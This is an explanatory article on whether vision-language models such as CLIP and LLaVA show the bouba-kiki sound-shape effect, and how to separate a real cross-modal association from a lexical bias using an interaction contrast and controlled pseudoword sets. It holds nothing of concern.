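# Telling a learned link between word forms and images from a bias towards certain words in vision-language models

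## The bouba-kiki test and the models it is applied to

The bouba-kiki effect is the human tendency to match invented words such as "bouba" to round shapes and words such as "kiki" to jagged ones. Psychologists have studied it for almost a century, mostly as evidence that the form of a word can carry some of its meaning. Since 2023, researchers have run versions of the test on vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that learn from images and text together and can score or describe how well the two match.

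A VLM that gives the human answer may have learned a cross-modal association, which links a property of the word's form to a visual property, so that the word's score changes with the image. It may instead have a lexical bias, scoring some words above others whatever the image shows, and this fixed preference happens to match the human answer on some trials.

### The effect in people

The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described the effect in 1929 with two line drawings, one smoothly curved and one jagged. In the 1947 edition of his book, the names were "maluma" and "takete". Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024) point out in *What does Kiki look like?* that his account was more an anecdote than an experiment. Experiments came later. Fryer, Freeman and Pring (2014) describe one from 1961 in which English- and Swahili-speaking schoolchildren showed the same preference with "uloomo"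 and "takete". The words "bouba" and "kiki" became popular after 2001 through Ramachandran and Hubbard's *Synaesthesia*, which papers on VLMs still cite for the claim that 95% of people give the name "kiki" to the jagged figure.

That percentage comes from an easy version of the task. The participant sees both figures and assigns both names, so the shapes and the words are easy to contrast, and choosing a name for one figure determines the name of the other. *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems* (Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier experiment in which the share of expected answers fell from 80% to 60% when the images appeared one after the other.

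For their own, stricter test, they analysed the answers of 917 people who between them spoke 25 languages from nine families, written in ten scripts. Each participant looked at a round and a spiky shape on a screen, heard a recording of one word, and chose the shape that matched it. Participants heard the other word in a second trial, and the order of the words was random. One phonetician made all the recordings, so everyone heard the same sounds.

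Ćwiek and colleagues counted a participant as showing the effect only if they matched bouba to the round shape and kiki to the spiky one. Someone who picks the round shape both times because they like it fails under this rule, whereas an average over trials would count their one correct answer as partial success. The chance of passing by guessing is 25% if the two guesses are independent, and 50% if the participant guesses once and gives the remaining shape to the other word. Ćwiek and colleagues used the 50% baseline, which is harder to beat.

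Against that baseline, they estimated that 72% of participants matched both words, with a 95% credible interval from 56% to 82%. The raw figures ranged from 36% for Romanian to 100% for Swedish, and the rate was reliably above half in 17 of the 25 languages. The effect is widespread, but much weaker than the 95% figure would suggest. On first trials alone, listeners reliably matched bouba to the round shape in 22 languages, but kiki to the spiky shape in only 11. A mild general preference for the round shape would produce this pattern, which is another reason to score the two words together. The sample is also limited because it grew out of the researchers' own contacts, and about 80% of participants spoke English as a first or second language.

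Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. One explanation is how the words sound and are pronounced. /k/ and /i/ are abrupt and high in frequency and require sharp movements of the tongue, whereas /b/ and /u/ are lower and smoother. Another is the shape of the letters, since "k" and "i" are angular and "b", "o" and "u" are rounded. Ćwiek and colleagues found little support for letter shape as the main cause. Speakers of languages in Roman script showed the effect more often (75% against 63%), but this difference was not reliably distinguishable from zero in their model, and how round or spiky the words looked in other scripts did not predict how readers of those scripts answered. Fort and Schwartz (2022), in *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma*, propose that people learn the link from experience with objects, because a round object striking or rolling along a surface makes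 a lower and more continuous sound than a spiky object of the same size. Results from chicks complicate any explanation that relies on learning alone. Loconsole and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, report that chicks one and three days old approached the spiky shape on hearing "kiki" and the round one on hearing "bouba", and they infer a mechanism that is present before much experience.

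### From a word and a picture to a score

A person shown a jagged outline drawing and asked whether it is a "kitaki" or a "bodubo" would be expected to choose "kitaki". Both names are pseudowords, which are invented, pronounceable strings of letters with no dictionary meaning. To give a model the same choice, a researcher can pair the drawing with two sentences, "The label for this image is kitaki" and "The label for this image is bodubo", and compare the model's scores for the two pairings.

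CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two separate networks, a text encoder and an image encoder. Before the text encoder runs, a fixed procedure splits the sentence into tokens, the units that the model processes. A common word is usually one token, but a pseudoword such as "kitaki" usually becomes several, perhaps "kit" and "aki", and some of these may also occur in real words. The text encoder then looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, a sentence or an image.

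The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. In most of these networks, the central operation in a layer is attention. For each token, the layer computes how much weight to give to other tokens in the sequence, then adds a mixture of their contents, weighted accordingly, to that token's list. This is how "kit" and "aki" can function together as one unfamiliar name in a sentence about an image. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. After the last layer, the text encoder outputs a single embedding for the whole sentence.

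The image encoder turns the drawing into one embedding of the same length as the sentence's. Different versions of CLIP use different image encoders. A ResNet slides small filters across the picture, whereas a Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and processes them much as the text encoder processes tokens. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) examined a version whose embeddings are 1,024 numbers long.

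CLIP's score for the match is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For a sentence embedding *u* and an image embedding *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u* as a vector. The value lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. During training CLIP received some 400 million images with their captions, and the training procedure adjusted both encoders so as to raise the similarity of each image to its own caption and lower its similarity to the captions of other images. Nobody trained it to match made-up names to abstract outlines, so whatever score "kitaki" gets is a by-product.

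Suppose, with invented figures, that the jagged drawing has a similarity of 0.27 with the kitaki sentence and 0.24 with the bodubo sentence. The higher score goes to the word a person would choose. But if a round drawing then yields 0.26 and 0.23, kitaki again scores higher by the same margin. Both scores have fallen equally, so the choice of word doesn't depend on which of the two drawings is shown, and testing the jagged drawing alone would not have revealed this.

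Models such as Molmo and LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, have a different design. An image encoder, often the ViT version of CLIP, produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small set of additional layers, called a connector, converts these lists into the format of a language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes the converted patches and the tokens of the question as one sequence, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. When asked whether the drawing shows a kitaki or a bodubo, such a model produces one of the names one token at a time. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) reports that developers commonly keep a finished vision model fixed and train only light connecting layers between it and the language model.

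This difference affects where researchers can look for an explanation. CLIP processes word and image separately until the final comparison, so they can study the embedding of "kitaki" without a picture. Molmo and LLaVA combine word and image inside the language model's layers. That language model also assigns some strings of letters a higher probability of coming next than others, which can favour one name before the picture has any influence.

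### What the studies disagree about

Alper and Averbuch-Elor reported strong evidence for the effect in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions using a CLIP text encoder. Verhoef and colleagues, and later Kouwenhoven and colleagues, modelled their tests more closely on the experiments with people. They presented models with controlled round and jagged images, examined which words scored highest, and found no consistent effect. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because the methods compare different things. Alper and Averbuch-Elor mainly compared pseudowords with adjectives such as "spiky" and "plump", or with pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from the pseudowords. A model could link the spelling of "kitaki" to the word "spiky" without scoring "kitaki" highest for an unfamiliar jagged outline. Kouwenhoven and colleagues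 accept that the earlier work shows a relationship between word forms and the concepts of roundness and jaggedness, but they doubt that it shows a link to what is in the image.

In both lines of work, the models receive written words and no sound, so the experiments test spelling. Human explanations based on hearing speech sounds, moving the tongue or hearing objects roll therefore apply poorly to these models. The account based on letter shapes applies only indirectly, because the text encoder receives each token as an entry in a list and not as a picture of letters. The image encoder, however, may have learned letter shapes from printed words in its training pictures. Spelling does partly reflect sound, and real vocabularies contain relevant patterns. Ćwiek and colleagues cite a finding that English nouns for round things, such as "balloon", are more likely to have rounded vowels and lip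 consonants than nouns for spiky things. A model could learn such patterns from text.

Comparisons with people need care for the same reason. Participants in the cross-cultural study heard the words and did not see them written. Ćwiek and colleagues review an experiment in which English speakers' ratings of written words depended on how angular the letters were, while the sounds the letters stood for had no effect. A human result with printed words therefore may not reflect sound, and it is hard to compare with results from a model that receives neither sounds nor letter shapes.

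Some newer models do accept audio. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave several of them constructed words in ordinary spelling, in phonetic transcription and as synthetic speech. The models did well at choosing between the adjectives "sharp" and "round", but the test involved no pictures. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the human task by playing the recordings from the cross-cultural study to four models that accept both sound and images, and having each choose between the round and the spiky shape.

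One of these models, Qwen3-Omni, chose the pointed shape about four times out of five regardless of the word. It matched kiki to the pointed shape on 77% of trials, which on its own would look like a sizable kiki effect, but matched bouba to the round shape on only 18%. Another, Gemma4-E4B, always chose whichever shape came first in the list. When the same models rated shapes without any sound, their ratings followed human ratings almost perfectly, so poor perception of the shapes does not explain these results.

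Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, matched both words correctly every time, which a preference for one shape or one list position cannot explain. But when Tsai and colleagues had it rate 536 other spoken pseudowords for roundness and pointedness, its ratings correlated with the human averages at only 0.39, out of a maximum of 0.84 given the reliability of the human data. They think it plausible that the model got a perfect score because it recognised the two words from a famous experiment and drew on what it had learned about them, but they did not test this directly.

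What a positive result is evidence for depends on how the model produced it. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that a VLM that reproduces the effect could help to reveal what is crucial to it in people, since researchers know what the model has and lacks. A model that linked unfamiliar spellings to unfamiliar shapes without being able to hear would be informative in this way, but one that had learned the textbook answer, or that favoured "kitaki" over "bodubo" for every picture, would provide no evidence about where the human effect comes from.

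## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

At least six explanations could account for a VLM scoring "kiki" above "bouba" for a jagged drawing. Several can be true of the same model, but they predict different results for other words, images and models.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is lexical bias, a preference for some words over others regardless of the image. Verhoef and colleagues asked GPT-4o to build a two-syllable name for each drawing. It produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for a jagged drawing and 13 times for a curved one. BLIP-2 had the opposite preference, and its highest-scoring word always consisted of jagged-type syllables such as "kee". A researcher who tested GPT-4o only on curved drawings and BLIP-2 only on jagged ones would have reported a strong link between word form and shape in both models.

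A text-mediated association takes two steps. The text side places "kitaki" near a real word such as "sharp", and "sharp" is already linked to jagged images. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the first step is demanding because a language model must infer the word's surface form, its meaning and a resemblance between them during training. There is some evidence that models can do this. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 8,714 written nonwords on nine scales, including one from round to spiky. The nonwords formed pairs that differed in a single letter, such as "brev" and "brov". Sonorant consonants such as "m" and "l" led the models to rate a nonword as rounder, as they do for people. The task used no pictures, but all three models can process images,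 so the ratings do not show that the models learned the pattern from text alone.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, obtained much weaker results in Italian. Five language models received a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. Their choices matched those of individual participants on 48.5% to 58.8% of trials, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was reliably above 50%. FastText, a much simpler model that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, reached 66.3%. These results do not directly contradict Zhao's, because the task concerned meaning in general and four of the five models had trained mostly on English. But a researcher cannot assume that the first step holds for every model and every spelling.

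Even when both steps hold, the whole chain may not, because cosine similarity is not transitive. If "kitaki" has a similarity of 0.7 with "sharp", and "sharp" has a similarity of 0.3 with a jagged drawing, the similarity between "kitaki" and the drawing can be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.89. This may partly explain why the two versions of CLIP that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested matched real adjectives to the drawings about 80% of the time but matched pseudowords at around chance.

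Resemblance to a real word can produce the effect for one pseudoword but not for similar ones. Alper and Averbuch-Elor note that "donudo", one of their round-type pseudowords, resembles "doughnut". Stable Diffusion tends to draw recognisable objects for such words, so they removed close lookalikes before showing the pictures to people. Shared tokens can also create a resemblance that a reader would not notice. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's tokeniser divides "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", but "glisten" into "g" and "listen". They also cite earlier work in which language models overestimated the similarity of items that shared a token, even when the token was not a meaningful part of either item. One way to detect resemblance is to check whether the result depends on a few words. Zhao split the nonwords into random halves 100 times and estimated the effect of each letter in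 both halves. The estimates agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.92, so a handful of lookalikes can't have been responsible for the result.

Memory of the famous experiment is most plausible as an explanation when the test words are "bouba" and "kiki". A model whose training data included descriptions of the experiment may have learned from them which word goes with which shape. This is unlikely for the models in the 2023 study. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion English captions from those models' training dataset and found only 12 that contained both words in a relevant sense. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report that CLIP did not reliably match even the classic pairs, where memory should have helped most.

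Large chatbots are trained on far more than captions, and for them the question is open. Tsai and colleagues suspected that Gemini 3.5 Flash got its perfect score from memory. But when they played "kiki" to the same model without showing any shapes and asked in English whether it sounded round or pointed, it never answered "pointed", although it always did when they asked in Japanese. If the model was using a stored fact, that fact was available only under some prompts.

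The obvious way to exclude memory is to test with new words. In *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity*, Illion, Wang and Gabora (2026) had people, ChatGPT and Gemini invent words with an image for each, then had both models and new participants match the words to the images in sets of ten. Guessing would get 10% right. Gemini got about 50%, ChatGPT about 40% and people about 20%. Memory of "bouba" and "kiki" cannot explain this, but the images did not contrast round with jagged shapes, and the models did best on pairs they had made themselves. The matchers may also have relied on resemblance to real words, since Illion and colleagues removed only obvious compounds such as "textneck". New words also don't exclude memory of a general rule. A model that has learned from linguistics articles that /k/ and /t/ go with jagged shapes can apply this to a word nobody has written before.

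The shapes of the letters could explain the link, because words printed on signs, labels and book covers in training pictures often recur in the captions. The text encoder could therefore have learned to place words containing "k" near images with angular strokes. Zhao argues that letter shape cannot be the cause in people, because the effect also occurs in people blind from an early age and in infants who cannot read. That argument does not apply to a model trained on images of letters but not on speech.

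The letters that Alper and Averbuch-Elor used provide better evidence. They classified letters by sound, so some letters' shapes conflict with their class. The curved "s" is in the jagged set, and the straight "l" is in the round set. CLIP and Stable Diffusion separated the two sets almost perfectly, and "l" was among the letters with the roundest associations. If letter shape were the main cause, "l" should have been on the jagged side.

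The remaining explanation is that the model learned a link between letter patterns and shapes from captioned images. Captions for balloons, bubbles and balls often pair certain letter sequences with round outlines, so training could link those sequences directly to roundness. A new word built from them would then score higher with round images, even if the word "round" played no part in the match. Alper and Averbuch-Elor favour this kind of explanation. They also found a weaker effect in GALIP, an image generator that was not trained on the same captions, so the pattern is not limited to one dataset. However, their measurements do not separate this explanation from text mediation, because two of the four text-only encoders they tried sorted the pseudowords almost as well as CLIP.

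The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Swapped images" means the words stay the same while a jagged drawing replaces a round one, or the reverse.

| Explanation | New pseudowords | Swapped images | Text-only models | Internal interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical bias | A favoured word or class scores high with every image | The same word wins by the same margin | May have the same favourites | Changing the image's activations leaves the margin as it was |
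| Text-mediated association | Effect for any spelling that the text side places near "sharp" or "round" | Preference shifts with the image | Sort the words in the same way | Breaking the link between "sharp" and jagged images removes the effect |
| Resemblance or shared tokens | Effect only for words that resemble a relevant real word | Preference shifts, for those words only | Often show the same resemblances | Replacing the shared token removes the effect for that word |
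| Memory of the experiment | No effect, unless the model applies a remembered rule | Preference shifts for the famous words | Can give the textbook answer if they have read it | Removing descriptions of the experiment from training removes the effect |
| Letter shapes | Effect follows the look of the letters, so "l" goes with jagged and "s" with round | Preference shifts with the image | No effect | Disabling image features that respond to printed letters removes the effect |
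| Letter patterns learned from captioned images | Graded effect that follows the letter patterns in captions | Preference shifts with the image | No effect beyond what text alone teaches | Effect survives a broken link between "sharp" and jagged images, but not retraining on scrambled captions |

### The interaction contrast

Only lexical bias predicts no shift when the images change places, which makes it possible to remove by subtraction. Let *s*(image, word) be the model's score for a pairing. The interaction contrast is

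*D* = [*s*(round, bouba) − *s*(round, kiki)] − [*s*(jagged, bouba) − *s*(jagged, kiki)].

The first bracket is the preference for "bouba" given the round image, and the second is the same preference given the jagged image. *D* is positive when the preference is stronger given the round image than given the jagged one, as it is in people. In CLIP, *D* is the dot product of the difference between the two word vectors and the difference between the two image vectors.

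Take these invented cosine similarities:

| Image | bouba | kiki | Preference for bouba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Jagged | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

*D* is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02. The model picks "bouba" for both images, so it fails any test that requires both answers to be right. But each word scores higher with its expected image than with the other one, so the association is positive, though a larger lexical bias hides it in the model's choices.

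Converting the scores to probabilities hides it almost as well. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, about 100 in the released models, before it computes probabilities. With two words to choose from,

*P*(bouba | image) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 × [*s*(image, bouba) − *s*(image, kiki)])).

This gives 0.999 for the round image and 0.993 for the jagged one, a difference that looks negligible on a bar chart. But the odds of "bouba" against "kiki" fall from about 1,097 to 1 for the round image to 148 to 1 for the jagged one, a factor of exp(100 × 0.02), or about 7.4. If the same *D* of 0.02 occurred without lexical bias, the preferences would be 0.01 and −0.01, and the probability of "bouba" would be 0.73 for the round image and 0.27 for the jagged one. The association is equally strong with and without the bias, but it produces a smaller difference in probability when the probabilities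 are near 0 or 1.

The scale of analysis therefore matters to the published disagreement about CLIP. Verhoef and colleagues found that CLIP's top-scoring syllables varied with the shape of the drawing, as they do in people, but found no reliable effect when they analysed the probabilities of all the syllables. Their statistical model used raw probabilities instead of log-odds, so it could have missed a shift like the one in the example. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that CLIP mostly chose the same few labels whatever the image, and take this as further evidence against an association. That inference is too strong, because the example produces the same pattern with a positive *D*. Neither result shows that CLIP has an association, but analysing top choices or raw probabilities cannot rule one out.

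### What the contrast leaves in

To see why *D* removes lexical bias, split each score into parts:

*s*(*i*, *w*) = *m* + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*w*) + *c*(*i*, *w*).

Here *m* is a constant, *a*(*i*) is how high image *i* scores regardless of the word, *b*(*w*) is how high word *w* scores regardless of the image, and *c*(*i*, *w*) is the part of the score that depends on the combination. The lexical bias is in *b*, and it cancels because *b*(bouba) − *b*(kiki) occurs in both brackets of *D*. The image term *a* cancels within each bracket, which removes any general preference for round images, such as the one Kouwenhoven and colleagues found in the ResNet version of CLIP.

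This works only if the bias adds the same amount for each image. Suppose all differences between words were smaller for the jagged drawing, perhaps because it looked less like the training pictures. A preference for "bouba" that had nothing to do with shape could then measure 0.07 with the round drawing and 0.05 with the jagged one, as in the example. Testing more word pairs would reveal this, because the same shrinkage makes *D* negative when the bias favours the jagged-type word. If *D* stays positive whichever word the bias favours, this shrinkage cannot explain it.

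The other five explanations all contribute to *c*, and *D* retains them. Suppose the text side gives each word a sharpness *t*(*w*), the image side gives each image a jaggedness *g*(*i*), and the product of the two adds to the score. Then

*D* = [*t*(bouba) − *t*(kiki)] × [*g*(round) − *g*(jagged)].

If *t* is −0.1 for "bouba" and 0.1 for "kiki", and *g* is −0.05 for the round image and 0.05 for the jagged one, then *D* is (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.02. *D* is the same regardless of why "kiki" has a sharp *t*. The cause could be a position near "sharp", a resemblance to "kite", web pages about the experiment, the angular look of its letters, or captions of jagged things.

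Better behavioural tests can shorten this list. Memory of the famous pair can't explain results on a large set of new words, varied tokens make a shared resemblance unlikely, and letters whose shapes and sounds suggest different images test the letter-shape explanation. But text mediation and a link learned from captioned images both predict a graded effect for new words and a preference that shifts with the image. To separate these two, researchers have to examine whether the model's internal route from "kitaki" to a jagged image passes through its representation of words like "sharp", or change what the model learned.

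### Whether a text-mediated association is genuine

Suppose they look, and the route does pass through "sharp". Researchers disagree about whether the model then has the bouba-kiki effect.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues would say that it does not, because such a route may reflect only the vocabulary of one language. Their main evidence is a replication with Japanese VLMs by Iida and Funakura, who did not find the expected effect even though Japanese is rich in sound-symbolic words. Many of those words pair /p/ with roundness, such as "pocha-pocha" for "chubby", whereas the usual classification puts /p/ on the jagged side. A model that follows Japanese vocabulary will therefore depart from the supposedly universal pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also distinguish learning about an effect from having the preference oneself. Studies of infants and chicks support their view, because neither can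 be using an adjective to match shapes. If the effect in people has the same basis, a model that depends on the word "sharp" reproduces the result by a different mechanism.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor make a more limited claim. They test each model as a whole, without asking which component is responsible, and do not assume that the models imitate human cognition. On that view, sound symbolism is present in captioned images, the models have learned it, and a link through the word "sharp" is one way of learning it. They also found positive results when they prompted a multilingual image generator in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian, although the results for "kiki" and "bouba" themselves barely differed in three of the four languages.

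It is also unclear whether adults avoid the detour. Someone who decides that "kiki" sounds sharp and then looks for the sharp shape has taken the same two steps, but you couldn't tell from their answer. The regularities that models absorb are also more than quirks of English spelling. Zhao played nonwords to native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic, who never saw them written. On letter contrasts drawn at random, the listeners chose the predicted nonword 68.4% of the time, and the non-native speakers' command of English made no difference.

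Much of the disagreement is about which claim the result has to support. A text-mediated association is enough to support the claim that a model's word scores depend on what the image shows. Calling that association spurious would group it with a lexical bias, which does not depend on the image. But it is not enough to support the claim that a VLM links letter patterns to visual form directly, or that its behaviour helps to explain the human effect. Those claims require *D* to stay positive when the model cannot use real adjectives to link the word form to the image.

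## Building pseudoword sets that control for frequency, length and tokens

The interaction contrast removes a preference for one word over another only if that preference is equally strong for both images. But how much an image changes a word's score can depend on how common the word's parts are and how many tokens it has, so researchers also have to control these properties when they build the words.

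### The published word sets

The classic pseudowords are poorly matched. "Bouba" has five letters and "kiki" has four, and only "kiki" repeats a single syllable. "Bouba" is also the start of the West African name Boubacar. Verhoef and colleagues found that CLIP gave "bouba" a surprisingly high probability whatever the shape. They did not look for the cause, but captions of people called Boubacar are one possible reason. "Maluma" and "takete" both have six letters, but Maluma is also the stage name of a Colombian singer, whom photo captions probably mention often.

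Results from a single pair are also unstable. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked "kiki" and "bouba" among 648 pseudowords by how much closer CLIP placed each one to adjectives like "sharp" than to adjectives like "round". Across nine prompts, "kiki" ranked from 67 percentile points above "bouba" to 35 below it. Results from the full set were much steadier, and the chance that a random jagged-type word ranked above a random round-type word stayed between 75% and 84%.

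Verhoef and colleagues took their syllables from a 2013 experiment in which Nielsen and Rendall asked people to invent names for shapes. The consonants are sonorants (m, n, l) or plosives (t, k, p), and the vowels are rounded (oo, oh, ah) or non-rounded (ee, ay, uh). Pairing every consonant with every vowel gives 36 syllables, nine for each combination of consonant and vowel type. Mixed syllables such as "koo" and "nee" let researchers estimate the effects of consonants and vowels separately.

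For two-syllable words, Verhoef and colleagues combined only the nine fully round-type and nine fully jagged-type syllables. This gives 324 words, half of which mix the two types. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed the 162 "pure" ones, such as "loonah" and "keepuh", which all have three consonants and three vowels. These are all the pure combinations the syllables allow, so nobody removed real words, and the jagged class includes "teepee", a pointed tent. Token counts are also uncontrolled. Verhoef and colleagues warn that a tokenizer might split off the "h" in "oh", which could suggest a jagged shape inside a round-type word.

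Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a three-syllable template in which the last syllable repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Jagged-type words combine the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e and i. Round-type words combine b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u. Both classes can also use the vowel a. Each class has 18 syllables, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 words. The template holds the number of letters, the number of syllables and the repetition constant, but it does not control how common the letters are. For example, x is rare in English, and 99 of the 324 jagged-type words contain it.

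Words with the same number of letters can also have different numbers of tokens. Tokenizers such as CLIP's start from single characters and repeatedly merge the sequences that are most common in a body of text. A word made of common sequences may become two tokens, while "xisixi" may become four. Alper and Averbuch-Elor did not change the tokenizer, so their jagged-type words may have more tokens on average than their round-type words.

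A third set, by Jeong and colleagues, excludes real words more strictly. Each pseudoword has two consonant-vowel syllables, built from 15 consonants and four vowels, which allows 3,600 combinations. They removed those whose pronunciation matched a dictionary entry in English, French, Japanese or Korean, which left 3,108, and then those that a speech synthesiser mispronounced, which left 2,930. Checking pronunciation can catch pseudowords that sound like real words but are spelled differently. They also gave each pseudoword a graded score for predicted sharpness, based on human ratings of its sounds, so researchers can test whether the effect grows with the score. However, the written words differ in length because some sounds take two letters in English.

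The choice of pseudoword set is probably not the main reason studies of CLIP disagree. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested Nielsen and Rendall's set as well as Alper and Averbuch-Elor's, and the results were mostly at chance for both. But neither set controls for frequency or tokens, so differences in these could have hidden a weak effect in both.

### How frequency distorts scores

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested how word frequency affects text-only language models, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, at three levels of frequency. The rarest words occur less than once in six million words of text. As the words became rarer, the average log-probability per word fell steadily in every base model, by 2.58 on average over the whole range. But the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, because the words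 in the two sentences were about equally rare and most of the drop in log-probability cancelled. A comparison of "bouba" with "kiki" can't rely on this cancellation, because the two words are not matched for frequency.

The penalty can also be larger than a word's frequency warrants. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a small language model trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights. With one setting, rare tokens typically received about a fifteenth of the probability their frequency justified, and with another the gap almost disappeared. If large models behave the same way, two VLMs trained on identical captions could penalise "xisixi" by different amounts, and counting words in the captions would not be enough to work out those amounts.

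CLIP outputs similarities rather than word probabilities, but word frequency can distort both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues' finding that rare words occupy less varied regions of the embedding space of BERT, a text encoder, which distorts similarity measures. A direction that separates "xisixi" from "momomo" in CLIP may therefore partly separate rare spellings from common ones. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the direction Alper and Averbuch-Elor built from their pseudowords also sorted real adjectives such as "jagged" and "chubby" almost perfectly.

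Other learned scores show a similar bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which rate chatbot answers. All ten gave higher ratings to more frequent words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and seven did so even when it asked for the worst.

How often a concept appears in training captions also matters. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that two CLIP models generally recognised groups of visual attributes better when captions mentioned them more often. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that the individual frequencies of two objects predict how well CLIP handles them together. This complicates the use of real adjectives as a control. CLIP matched real adjectives to the drawings far better than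 it matched pseudowords, but "sharp" and "round" are also very common. Reporting rare shape adjectives such as "rotund" separately would show how much of the gap is due to frequency.

Two equally common words can still differ in the words they occur with. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information:

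PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when captions contain *x* and *y* together more often than chance would predict. In generated images that each showed a target object with something else, CLIP named the target more accurately when the words for the two had a higher PMI in its training captions. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the pairs with the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" to questions whose words often occur together, whether or not "yes" was correct.

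Some of these differences between pseudowords need controlling and others do not. If the tokens of one name often occur in captions with the word "drawing", that name may score higher for every line drawing, which is a lexical bias. But if its tokens often occur in captions of round things, matching the pseudowords on that difference would remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

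Models such as LLaVA produce a name one token at a time. The log-probability of a name *w* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, given image *i*, is the sum

log *P*(*w* | *i*) = Σₖ log *P*(*t*ₖ | *i*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁).

Each token's log-probability is negative or zero, so names with more tokens tend to have lower sums. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, *n*, but *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that this average introduces another bias. When the language model Llama 3.1 sorted texts by topic, summing favoured short labels such as "Sports", while averaging favoured "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and so raises the average.

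Repetition could have the same effect in pseudowords. If the tokenizer splits "kiki" into "ki" and "ki", the second token is easy to predict from the first, which raises the word's average score. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's template reduces this problem because words in both classes repeat a syllable. The template may not remove the problem, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites evidence that language models copy rare tokens less reliably.

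The interaction contrast, *D*, does not solve the length problem either. Suppose that "kiki" has two tokens and "bouba" three, and that the round image raises the log-probability of every invented name by 0.6, whatever its form. With invented figures:

| Score | kiki, jagged | kiki, round | bouba, jagged | bouba, round | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −10.0 | −9.4 | −15.0 | −14.4 | 0 |
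| Averaged | −5.0 | −4.7 | −5.0 | −4.8 | −0.1 |

There is no association here, and the summed score correctly gives a *D* of zero, but averaging produces a reversed bouba-kiki effect. If the round image instead raises the log-probability of every token by 0.3, "bouba", with three tokens, gains 0.9 and "kiki", with two, gains 0.6. The averaged *D* is then zero, while the summed *D* is 0.3, a false positive. The right method depends on how the image affects the tokens, which a researcher does not know in advance.

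If both names have the same number of tokens, the averaged *D* is the summed *D* divided by that number, so the two always have the same sign. This makes token count the most important property to match for these models. CLIP's score is not a sum over tokens, so neither formula applies to it, and there is no simple way to correct its scores for length.

### Subtracting a word's score without the image

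Another way to correct for a favoured word is to measure its score when there is nothing to label and remove that baseline. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did this for text by dividing each label's length-averaged probability by its average probability for five inputs without content, including an empty string and "Lorem ipsum". Across eight classification tasks, this raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 54.7 to 63.5 out of 100. Without length-averaging, the same correction cut the score to 15.4, because short labels had high baselines and dividing by these lowered their scores too much.

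The equivalent for a VLM is to use a blank image or no image. In the notation of the previous section, subtracting the score for a blank image gives

*s*(*i*, *w*) − *s*(blank, *w*) = *a*(*i*) − *a*(blank) + *c*(*i*, *w*) − *c*(blank, *w*).

The correction removes the lexical bias *b*(*w*) but leaves *c*(blank, *w*), so it works only if the blank image matches every word equally well. A white square has straight edges and four corners. If these make it a better match for jagged-type names, the correction will lower their scores for every test image. Leaving out the image avoids this problem, but then "The label for this image is" refers to nothing. This isn't an option for CLIP, which needs an image to compute a score.

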